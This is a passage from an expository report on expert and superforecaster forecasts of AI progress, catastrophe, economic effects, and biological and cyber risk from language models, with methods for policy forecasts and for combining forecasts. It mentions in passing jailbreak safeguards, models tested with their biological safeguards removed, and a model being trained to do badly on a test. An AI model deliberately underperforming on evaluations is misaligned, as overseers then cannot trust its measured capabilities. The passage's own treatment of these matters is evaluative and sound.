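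The long horizon probably made agreement harder, because nobody could point to an event that would soon prove the other side wrong. The two groups also had different starting points. A forecaster who begins with base rates will notice that humanity has survived every technology so far, while an AI researcher may reply that none of those technologies could make its own plans. More facts about current AI systems don't settle whether past technologies are a good guide to AI.

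These results are now mainly of historical interest because the forecasts predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to be wary of preferring the lower risk estimates simply because superforecasters made them. It doesn't show that the higher estimates were right, since a forecaster can underestimate AI progress and still judge the danger correctly.

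### How LEAP works

The institute's current panel, LEAP, uses short, repeated surveys instead of the long debate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for monthly surveys over at least three years, starting in June 2025. The tenth survey closed in July 2026, so the pace has been slightly slower than monthly.

The institute began by listing people policymakers would be likely to consult. It looked for highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, people who had worked on leading AI models, and researchers at policy institutes. It also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part at least once: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

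The institute found superforecasters more easily. It invited 67 through Good Judgment, and 60 took part. It also recruited 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard on its earlier studies, and weighted their answers to match the US population on traits such as age, income and party. The weighting can't correct for other differences, and people who enjoy long surveys may think differently from those who don't.

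Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. If everyone completed 12 surveys, these payments would total about $870,000 a year, before prizes and staff. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey and experts 44, so superforecasters earned about $56 an hour and experts about $227. Nearly half of the superforecasters' written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'.

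Each survey has five or six questions. Participants give the probability of an event for some questions and a single number for others, such as the share of the panel that will hold a certain opinion in 2030. For quantities like electricity use, they usually give three numbers: a central forecast, a low one with a 25% chance that the result falls below it, and a high one with a 25% chance that the result exceeds it. The institute awards prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations. It doesn't publish how it judges the explanations, so that participants can't tailor them to the criteria.

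The three-number format helps separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree, neither of which a median shows. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each person's three numbers and pool the results. The variance of the pool equals the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their means. Across the questions where this was possible, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement for 51%.

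The median expert forecast was that people will use generative AI in 18% of American working hours in 2030. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from about 7% to 35%, so a department that planned for exactly 18% would ignore most of what the panel forecast.

### Forecasts of progress

In the first three surveys, conducted in 2025, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity, up from about 1%, and 15% of adults would use AI for companionship every day, up from 6%. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%, well below the 6.8% it would grow if the recent trend continued. Respondents weren't asked how much of this slowdown AI would cause, so the difference isn't an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

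This was still far less change than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

The fourth survey, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and the companies doing it. Recent graduates and other people with up to a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%. Experts also forecast that leading AI companies would be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, about 40% more than in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters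 Think About the Future of AI Research* reports these results and adds that, soon after the survey closed, a new model reached the score experts had forecast for 2030 on a hard coding test.

By spring 2026, forecasts had moved towards faster change. The eighth survey repeated a question from the first about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card; level 8, of the century, like electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, at 7.25.

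A small shift in the average can hide large changes in individual forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level in nine months, while 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some participants evidently drew opposite conclusions from the same AI progress.

In the survey that produced the median AGI date of 2050, experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century. Without that condition, the chance is about 20%. Officials preparing for AI that can outdo strong professionals at desk work may find this figure more useful than the median date, because a 20% chance is high enough to justify some planning now.

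The table compares the three groups' median forecasts on questions from several surveys.

| Question | Asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 2025 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
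| Year by which three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | Late 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Year by which AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Spring 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | May–June 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on only 4%, which fits the pattern from XPT. By spring 2026, they expected faster progress than the experts on some of the most important questions. Their median dates were two years earlier than the experts' for eight-hour software tasks and three years earlier for AGI (2047).

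A buyer has reason not to treat superforecasters as the cautious half of the panel. They may just change their minds more readily when the evidence changes, which is useful in a field where a forecast can go out of date within months. The evidence for this is still thin because it rests on a few questions, and the experts who stayed on the panel may differ from those who left. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then levelled off.

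### Risks and benefits

The ninth survey asked about catastrophe again, with the same threshold as XPT. This time people gave separate probabilities for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at most mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chances of a catastrophe caused by AI:

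| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, this panel's figure for 2100 is lower than the 12% that XPT's AI experts gave without that assumption, even though AI became much more capable between the two surveys. The most likely explanation is that XPT sought out people who studied AI risk, while LEAP's experts include many economists and computer scientists who don't. Officials who quote "AI experts" on extinction or catastrophe should therefore say which experts they mean.

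The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's overall estimates, without assuming either scenario, were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Giving rapid progress a 25% chance and treating every other future as slow would produce about the same figures. This calculation is approximate because medians don't combine exactly this way and some futures lie between the two scenarios, but it suggests that rapid progress would account for more than half of the overall risk by 2050 (0.25 × 5% = 1.25 of the 2 percentage points).

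Both groups gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. As the earlier table shows, experts thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050, and superforecasters were even more confident. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. The threshold is fairly low, since a single plane crash could kill 50 people. A briefing that presents this forecast next to the one about 10% of humanity should clearly explain the difference.

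Experts also expected faster AI progress to make cybercrime worse. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI. The median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. A department can use this kind of estimate in a budget because it is in dollars and the FBI publishes a new loss figure every year.

Another question was when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, though a minister might well have thought it did.

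The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would be the main cause of the fall in deaths, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from people who need them.

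None of the groups expected people to become much more satisfied with their lives. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advanced. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters point out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor Covid-19 moved the average much.

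The difference between forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress is at best a rough guide to the effect of AI itself, because worlds with rapid progress may also differ in other ways. For example, a long economic boom could pay for both AI research and better hospitals.

### What economists expect

Finance and employment ministries need forecasts of growth and jobs more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050.

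People first gave ordinary forecasts, taking everything into account. They then forecast the same quantities under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and estimated how likely each scenario was. In the moderate scenario, AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis could drive anywhere that people can. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. The scenarios described what AI could do, and the researchers reminded people that regulation or habit might delay its use.

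The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. This figure is a probability, unlike the 23% in LEAP's first survey. Yet the median respondent in every group forecast annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with the roughly 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect. The economists' reasons for still expecting a fairly normal economy included slow adoption, an ageing population and the long time earlier technologies took to raise productivity.

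Under rapid progress, economists forecast the following for 2050:

- economic growth of 3.5% a year (about 4% in the combined forecast of all the expert groups)
- a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, from 62% to 55%
- a rise to 80% in the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households

About half of the fall in labour force participation, or roughly 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. These changes would be large, but the United States has seen similar figures before. Growth was fast after the Second World War, and participation was lower before most women had paid jobs. LEAP's tenth survey gave a higher growth forecast of 5% in 2050 under rapid progress, but that was for all advanced economies and came from a different mix of experts.

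Karger and colleagues also examined why experts disagree about long-run growth. A person's overall growth forecast should be close to the average of their forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Two economists can therefore disagree because one expects faster AI progress, or because they expect the same AI progress to have different effects on growth.

Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 3% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The overall forecast is 2.2%. If the economist raises the probability of rapid progress to 60%, the forecast goes up only to 2.6%. But if the probability stays at 20% and the economist now expects rapid progress to bring 10% growth, the forecast goes up to 3.6%.

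Most of the experts' disagreement in the survey was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued in 2025 that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement. A finance ministry that commissioned another panel on AGI dates would leave most of the disagreement about growth unresolved. It would learn more by asking what limits growth once AI can do most office work, and how soon firms could overcome those limits.

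Differences between the five groups were small compared with the disagreement within each. The groups differed more on policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with more AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public favoured all three. These are opinions about what the government should do, so officials should keep them separate from the forecasts, even when the same economists supply both.

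### Who is missing

Few of LEAP's experts seem to share the company leaders' expectations. In the first survey, three-quarters of them thought that in 2030 no more than 30% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, which is closest to what the leaders have predicted. This may accurately reflect expert opinion, but it could also be partly a result of who agreed to take part.

Most people on the institute's list did not. The following figures group people by the field in which the institute first found them and omit some who joined in other ways.

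| Field | On the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

Employees of the top AI companies, the people closest to the newest systems, were especially hard to recruit. They made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. They may be too busy, or their employers' confidentiality rules may put them off. By contrast, people with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about risks from advanced AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered.

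The institute corrects for these gaps by weighting each person's answers so that the panel matches the original list on age, experience, employer and several other traits. The weighting raised the share of top-company staff to 16% and cut the share of people with ties to effective altruism to 12%, but it hardly changed the main results.

That is reassuring, but weighting assumes that the company staff who answered think like those who didn't. If people who expect AGI within three years are too busy working on it to complete a 44-minute survey, the method gives extra weight to colleagues who expect it later. Murphy and colleagues found almost no difference between the forecasts of industry staff, economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. Company staff may hold the same range of views as everyone else, but too few took part to rule out that those with the shortest timelines didn't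 respond.

If 20% of all relevant experts expected very fast progress but only 5% of the panel did, and the panel represented everyone else correctly, the true median would lie at roughly the 59th percentile of the panel's answers. On the question about working hours, the panel's median was 18% and its 75th percentile was 30%, so the true median would be around 22% or 23%, less than five points above the panel's.

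The rest of the distribution would be distorted more than the median. An official reading the panel's results would think one expert in twenty expected very fast progress, when the real figure was one in five. That error matters more than a small shift in the median for a government deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely but drastic change.

Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about AI progress over the previous 18 months, while most other groups had underestimated it, so the leaders' views are worth including. But an organiser who recruits people because they expect AGI soon is also determining the median forecast. It would be better to recruit extra staff from leading AI companies whatever their views, publish their forecasts separately, and weight them back to their proper share in the overall result.

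The organiser could also ask everyone who declined to take part one question that takes a minute to answer, such as when they expect AGI under the panel's definition. If their answers match the panel's, the commissioning department can put more trust in the median. If their dates are much earlier, the department will know roughly how far off the panel is.

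## Forecasting the effect of a policy

LEAP's experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute a 62% chance of a major AI disaster by 2050. That forecast may convince a minister that the government should act, but it doesn't help them choose between a licensing law, a larger inspectorate and waiting, because it doesn't estimate how far each option would lower the risk. The organiser of the Swift Centre's competition for AI policy briefs describes policy as a prediction of what the future is likely to be and a prediction of how an intervention would change it. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive provide only the first of these predictions.

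To estimate a policy's effect, a commissioner asks a panel for forecasts in pairs. One question might be, "If Parliament passes the licensing bill by the end of 2027, what is the chance of an AI disaster by the end of 2030?" The other would be the same, except that Parliament doesn't pass the bill by the end of 2027. The commissioner should define the bill as carefully as the disaster, including who must hold a licence and when the rules take effect. The same people should answer both questions, so that any difference between the forecasts isn't due to a change of forecasters.

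In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive writes that conditional policy forecasts are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers, but that prediction markets have no good way to collect causal ones. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome in the futures where the policy happens, while a causal forecast compares the same future with and without the policy. A policy can make an outcome less likely even if that outcome is more likely in the futures where the policy happens than in those where it doesn't.

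### How a good law can look harmful

Suppose forecasters think the next few years of AI development will probably be calm, but may be alarming, with frequent near misses and worrying test results. Politicians are much more likely to pass a safety law in the alarming scenario. The law would halve the risk of a serious incident in either scenario.

| | Calm world | Alarming world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 70% | 30% |
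| Chance that the law passes | 20% | 80% |
| Incident risk without the law | 5% | 30% |
| Incident risk with the law | 2.5% | 15% |

Of 1,000 hypothetical futures, 700 are calm and 300 are alarming. The law passes in 140 of the calm ones and 240 of the alarming ones, 380 in all. Incidents happen in about 40 of those 380, so the risk of an incident given that the law passes is about 10%. Of the 620 futures without the law, 560 are calm and 60 are alarming. Incidents happen in 46 of them, or about 7%.

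A panel that answered both conditional questions perfectly would therefore report a higher risk with the law than without it, even though the law lowers the risk. The comparison is confounded because the law is more likely to pass in alarming futures, which make up 63% of the futures with the law and 10% of those without it. An official could easily misread the panel's answers as evidence that the law does harm. A minister deciding today wants the causal figures, because signing the bill wouldn't turn a calm world into an alarming one. The risk would be 6.25% if the law applied in all 1,000 futures and 12.5% if it applied in none.

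The bias can also make a law look more effective than it is. If careful governments tend to pass safety laws and also fund good inspectors, some of the law's apparent benefit in the conditional forecasts will come from the inspectors' work.

Scoring makes the problem worse. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract that pays £1 if an incident happens, and refunds everyone if the law doesn't pass. Its fair price is about 10 pence. A trader who understands that the law would cut the risk to 6.25%, and so sells at 6.25 pence, will lose about 4 pence per contract on average whenever the law passes. A prediction poll that scores people only when the law passes also rewards a forecast of 10%. Skilled forecasters with good incentives will give the conditional probability, because that is what the scoring rewards.

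### Asking for the causal answer

One remedy is to fix the background conditions. The commissioner defines the alarming world by something observable before the vote, such as three serious AI incidents in a year, and asks for the risk with and without the law in each world. In the example, forecasters would put the risk in the calm world at 2.5% with the law and 5% without it, and in the alarming world at 15% and 30%, so the law halves the risk in both. Weighting the two worlds by their current probabilities of 70% and 30% gives the correct overall risks of 6.25% with the law and 12.5% without it.

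Holding conditions constant removes only the confounding that the commissioner has thought of. The conditions also have to come before the policy. If the panel held constant the number of dangerous models released after the law took effect, its forecast would leave out any benefit from preventing those releases.

The other remedy is to ask about a policy imposed by chance or some outside force. For example, forecasters might imagine that the vote is tied and a coin toss decides it. The result of the toss is unrelated to AI, so they have no reason to assume a more alarming world if the law passes. However, nobody can ever score their answers.

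A government can solve that problem by actually randomising the policy where possible. A regulator able to inspect only ten of twenty companies this year could choose them by lottery and ask the panel to forecast security failures in each group. Any systematic difference between the groups would be due to the inspections, and both forecasts could be scored. With so few companies, though, chance could easily hide a small effect. No country can apply a national law by lottery, so for most legislation the commissioner will have to rely on fixed conditions and imagined coin tosses.

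### Biological risk from language models

The best-known panel study of AI safeguards concerns epidemics. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Respondents then gave the same forecast on the assumption that language models had reached one of thirteen levels of ability by early 2026, and again with safeguards in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the median expert's answers:

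| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and in the supply of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of new capabilities. The safeguards in the last row are measures that stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, and a law requiring suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, reducing the total from 1.25% to 0.4%. Since the epidemic in question kills more than 100,000 people, this would save at least 850 expected lives a year. A health ministry that believed AI would reach this level could compare that benefit with the cost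 of the measures. A ministry able to pass only the screening law would need a separate estimate for screening alone.

The last two rows assume the same AI capability, so the comparison avoids the main error in the example, where the law passes because the danger has grown. Some confounding may remain if forecasters imagined that governments in a world with compulsory screening also cooperate well in general, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

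Some of the fivefold increase to 1.5% may come from abilities the test doesn't measure, because an AI that matches top virologists on one test has probably become better at many other things. A regulator can still use the forecast to judge how worried to be when an AI reaches that score. But it shouldn't expect the extra risk to disappear if a company merely trains its model to do badly on the test.

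Most of the panel didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched them in April 2025, before Williams and colleagues published the study in July. An official who accepted the panel's forecasts could have replaced 0.3% with 1.5% immediately.

After the o3 result came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing so many people. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members, but it suggests that conditional forecasts can be a poor guide to what forecasters will believe once the condition comes true. People may give a single test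 result too much weight when they imagine it, or explain it away when it happens. We can't tell from the panels' answers which of these mistakes, if either, they made.

### Forecasting a randomised trial

Parry and colleagues were mainly interested in a trial whose own results avoid confounding. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Before the results came out, the panel forecast how many people in each group would complete all three.

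| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them noisy. If the trial's two groups were of similar size, about five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI.

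Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

In the two studies, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test but overestimated how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. Regulators deciding what should trigger new rules have reason to give trials like Active Site's more weight than written tests, although trials are slower and more expensive.

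Parry and colleagues also asked the panel about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The panel's median forecast of outbreak risk for 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A government could repeat the trial every year and decide in advance which safeguards to introduce if the success rate reaches 25%. The panel didn't expect it to reach that level soon. Its median forecasts for the AI group's success rate were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

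A trial of this kind measures how access to AI affects novices' performance under the trial's conditions. Estimating how likely their success is to lead to an epidemic still requires judgement, including about how many people would want to cause one and whether anyone would stop them.

### Comparing release policies for cyber risk

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, used a similar method to study malicious software that spreads by itself and destroys data. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in each round. Respondents estimated the chance of at least one such attack doing $10 billion of damage in 2026. They first assumed that AI would not improve further, and then that it had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build especially powerful attack tools. Under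 the second assumption, the median expert's forecast rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's from about 5% to 15%.

The 41% figure assumes that companies let anyone download the AI model and give it no safeguards, and an official who quotes it should say so. Respondents also considered two other release policies. Under one, companies keep the model on their own servers and train it to refuse harmful requests. Under the other, selected defenders get four months' unrestricted access before anyone can download it. The median respondent in both groups thought each policy would reduce the risk, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many weaknesses, and some thought the later open release would cancel much of the benefit. All three cases assume that hackers have the new ability, so comparing the forecasts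 is reasonably close to asking what effect each policy would have, though the sample is too small to rank the two alternatives.

The survey also shows why a commissioner should check the baseline before trusting the increase. The median expert expected total damage from these attacks to rise from about $15 billion to $67 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti found the $15 billion baseline implausible because past damage from major attacks averaged around $1 billion a year, and they put more weight on their other estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a more detailed approach, presenting nine risk models and drawing some estimates from a Delphi study of experts.

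The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031 or 2032 (the report gives both years), and the median superforecaster expected it two years earlier. Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, after the survey had ended. Halstead and Righetti think that an unrestricted model of that standard might already meet the condition, and that the forecast dates now look too late. A department that wants a response ready should therefore commission conditional forecasts well before the panel's expected date.

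### Two workshops and a competition

Unlike the studies above, which started from a risk, a two-day workshop in 2023 started from policies. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development, held it to help US policymakers find the measures that would most reduce existential risk from AI. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, ranked them, and matched about twenty of the most important with policies. Teams of experts, each with at least one professional forecaster, then gave probabilities.

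One conclusion concerned controls on AI hardware. The forecast probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% in one scenario, presumably the one with stricter controls, and 68% in the other. Having fewer leading developers might make agreements easier to reach, but the forecasts don't measure any gain in safety. Metaculus describes them as having only "low to moderate resilience". About 20 people took part, and only five or six answered the average question.

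In one story from the workshop, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outcry leads to a treaty banning the largest AI training runs. A forecaster with this story in mind would be estimating the risk "given a treaty" for a world that had already suffered a major attack. This confounding could make the treaty look useless even if it prevented a second attack.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked workshop participants to forecast whether a US government-led project would be the first to build advanced AI. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines advanced AI as a system that makes AI research ten times faster. Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and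 acquired the finished system. The overall forecast was 34%, with averages of 40% for the five policy experts and 28% for the six professional forecasters.

The organisers gave participants data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of notable AI developments, so the choice of comparison mattered a great deal. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts partly because of the data, though mostly by small amounts. First answers still predicted final ones very well. Several participants overlooked the condition in the question about military control, which made their early answers invalid. A commissioner can guard against this by having forecasters restate each condition in their own words before giving a number.

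These forecasts support the advice to prepare for either outcome. They don't measure any policy's effect, but they do describe a condition that matters to many policies. A safety law that bound only private developers would not cover the government's own project, which on these figures has about a one in three chance of building the first such system. Officials could ask a panel how well the law would work if a private developer built the system first and how well it would work if the government did, then weight the answers by the probability of each outcome.

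The Swift Centre's competition asked entrants to turn a forecast into a recommendation. The Centre's professional forecasters gave probabilities for events in the next 18 to 24 months, including a crash in AI investment and job changes in British finance and IT. Each entrant chose one forecast and set out up to three options for a Secretary of State, which could include doing nothing. Entrants had to explain the costs and risks of the options and how the government would carry them out, then recommend one. They could challenge the forecast if they gave reasons.

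Each entry made its own recommendation, so the competition reached no joint conclusion. The briefs the organiser singled out covered subjects such as India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips, and British military doctrine on autonomous weapons. The forecasters had supplied only the first of the organiser's two predictions, so the entrants had to judge for themselves how much each option would change the outcome. The centre could fill that gap by sending the best options back to its forecasters and asking for the probability of the outcome under each one, including doing nothing, with today's conditions held fixed.

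## Combining forecasts

Suppose a panel of five answers one of the questions written for the employment minister: will the number of administrative and secretarial jobs fall by at least 20% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030? Their probabilities are 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 70%. The department wants a single figure, which depends heavily on the formula used to combine the five.

| Method | Formula | Result |
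|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 25% |
| Median | The middle answer | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), converted back to a probability as o / (1 + o) | 15% |
| The same, extremised | oᵃ / (1 + oᵃ), here with a = 1.5 | 7% |
| Mean weighted by past accuracy | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | Depends on who has the best record |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). The panel's odds are about 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.67 and 2.33. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.18, which is a probability of 15%. Extremising pushes an aggregate away from 50%. For example, raising the odds of 0.18 to the power 1.5 gives odds of 0.076, or a probability of 7%.

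Suppose a cheaper version of the retraining scheme is worth funding if the chance is above 20%. It would be funded using the mean, but not using any of the other three results. An official who sees the answers before choosing a formula can therefore pick one that gives the decision they already wanted. The commissioner should write down the method before the questions go out, including any weights, the power, and how to treat late answers and answers of 0% or 100%. The other results can go in an annex so that readers can check how much the choice mattered.

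### Means, medians and odds

Combining people's answers helps because some of their errors cancel out. The classic case is Francis Galton's study of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives the true weight as 1,198 pounds and the median guess as 1,207, an error of 0.75%.

The mean uses everyone's answer, but careless answers can distort it, especially when the event is unlikely. If the true chance is 5%, a guess can be at most five points too low but can easily be 50 points too high. The median is much less sensitive to such answers and gives people less reason to exaggerate. If the panellist at 70% said 99% to alarm the minister, the mean would rise from 25% to 31% and the median would stay at 10%.

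The median's advantage over the mean is greatest in crowds of mixed ability. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares the two on ForecastBench, a set of questions for testing AI systems against people. For members of the public, the median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159 (lower is better). For superforecasters, the scores were almost equal, at 0.111 and 0.112.

However, the median is unstable when a panel is split. If the panellist at 10% dropped out and the replacement said 40%, the median would jump from 10% to 40%. Medians can also fail to add up to 100% when a question has several possible outcomes. If three people forecast slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10% and the medians total 30%. The means are about 33% each and total 100%.

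The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to very confident answers than the arithmetic mean does. If the panellist at 2% said 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 15% to 6%. This drop improves the forecast if the panellist has found decisive evidence, but is a serious error if they typed a small number without much thought. A single answer of 0% would make the aggregate zero, so organisers using this method must set a minimum, such as 0.1%, in advance.

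### Giving more weight to better forecasters

The Good Judgment Project's formula, which gave a large improvement over a plain average, changed as the project gathered data. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used in the fourth and final season. It first dropped older forecasts, keeping only the most recent 20% for teams of ordinary volunteers. It then weighted people mainly by past accuracy. The most accurate person counted about 16 times as much as the median person in ordinary teams, and 13 times as much in superforecaster teams. Finally, it extremised the weighted mean.

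The method used to combine forecasts can change which of two forecasting systems is more accurate. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, an experiment with more than 2,400 people and 261 events, found that prediction markets were more accurate than the simple mean of a prediction poll. But when the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by accuracy and recalibrated the result, team polls were more accurate than the markets.

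Choosing the right people may matter more than choosing the right formula. On 136 questions in the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared 139 superforecasters with 430 other volunteers, all of them working in teams. With the full formula, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.078 and the others' was 0.102, on the 0-to-1 scale. A plain average of the superforecasters' answers still had 15% less error than the full formula applied to the other volunteers' answers. Talent may not explain the whole gap, as in the earlier seasons. RAND's paid forecasters also beat its wider crowd.

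Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a smaller scale in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question from the same tournament and kept the best 10 or 20 by various indicators. Medians generally did better than means. Choosing people by their accuracy in the previous season gave some of the clearest gains, and accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next. However, the accuracy measure gave credit for answering more questions, so some of the correlation may reflect persistence rather than skill.

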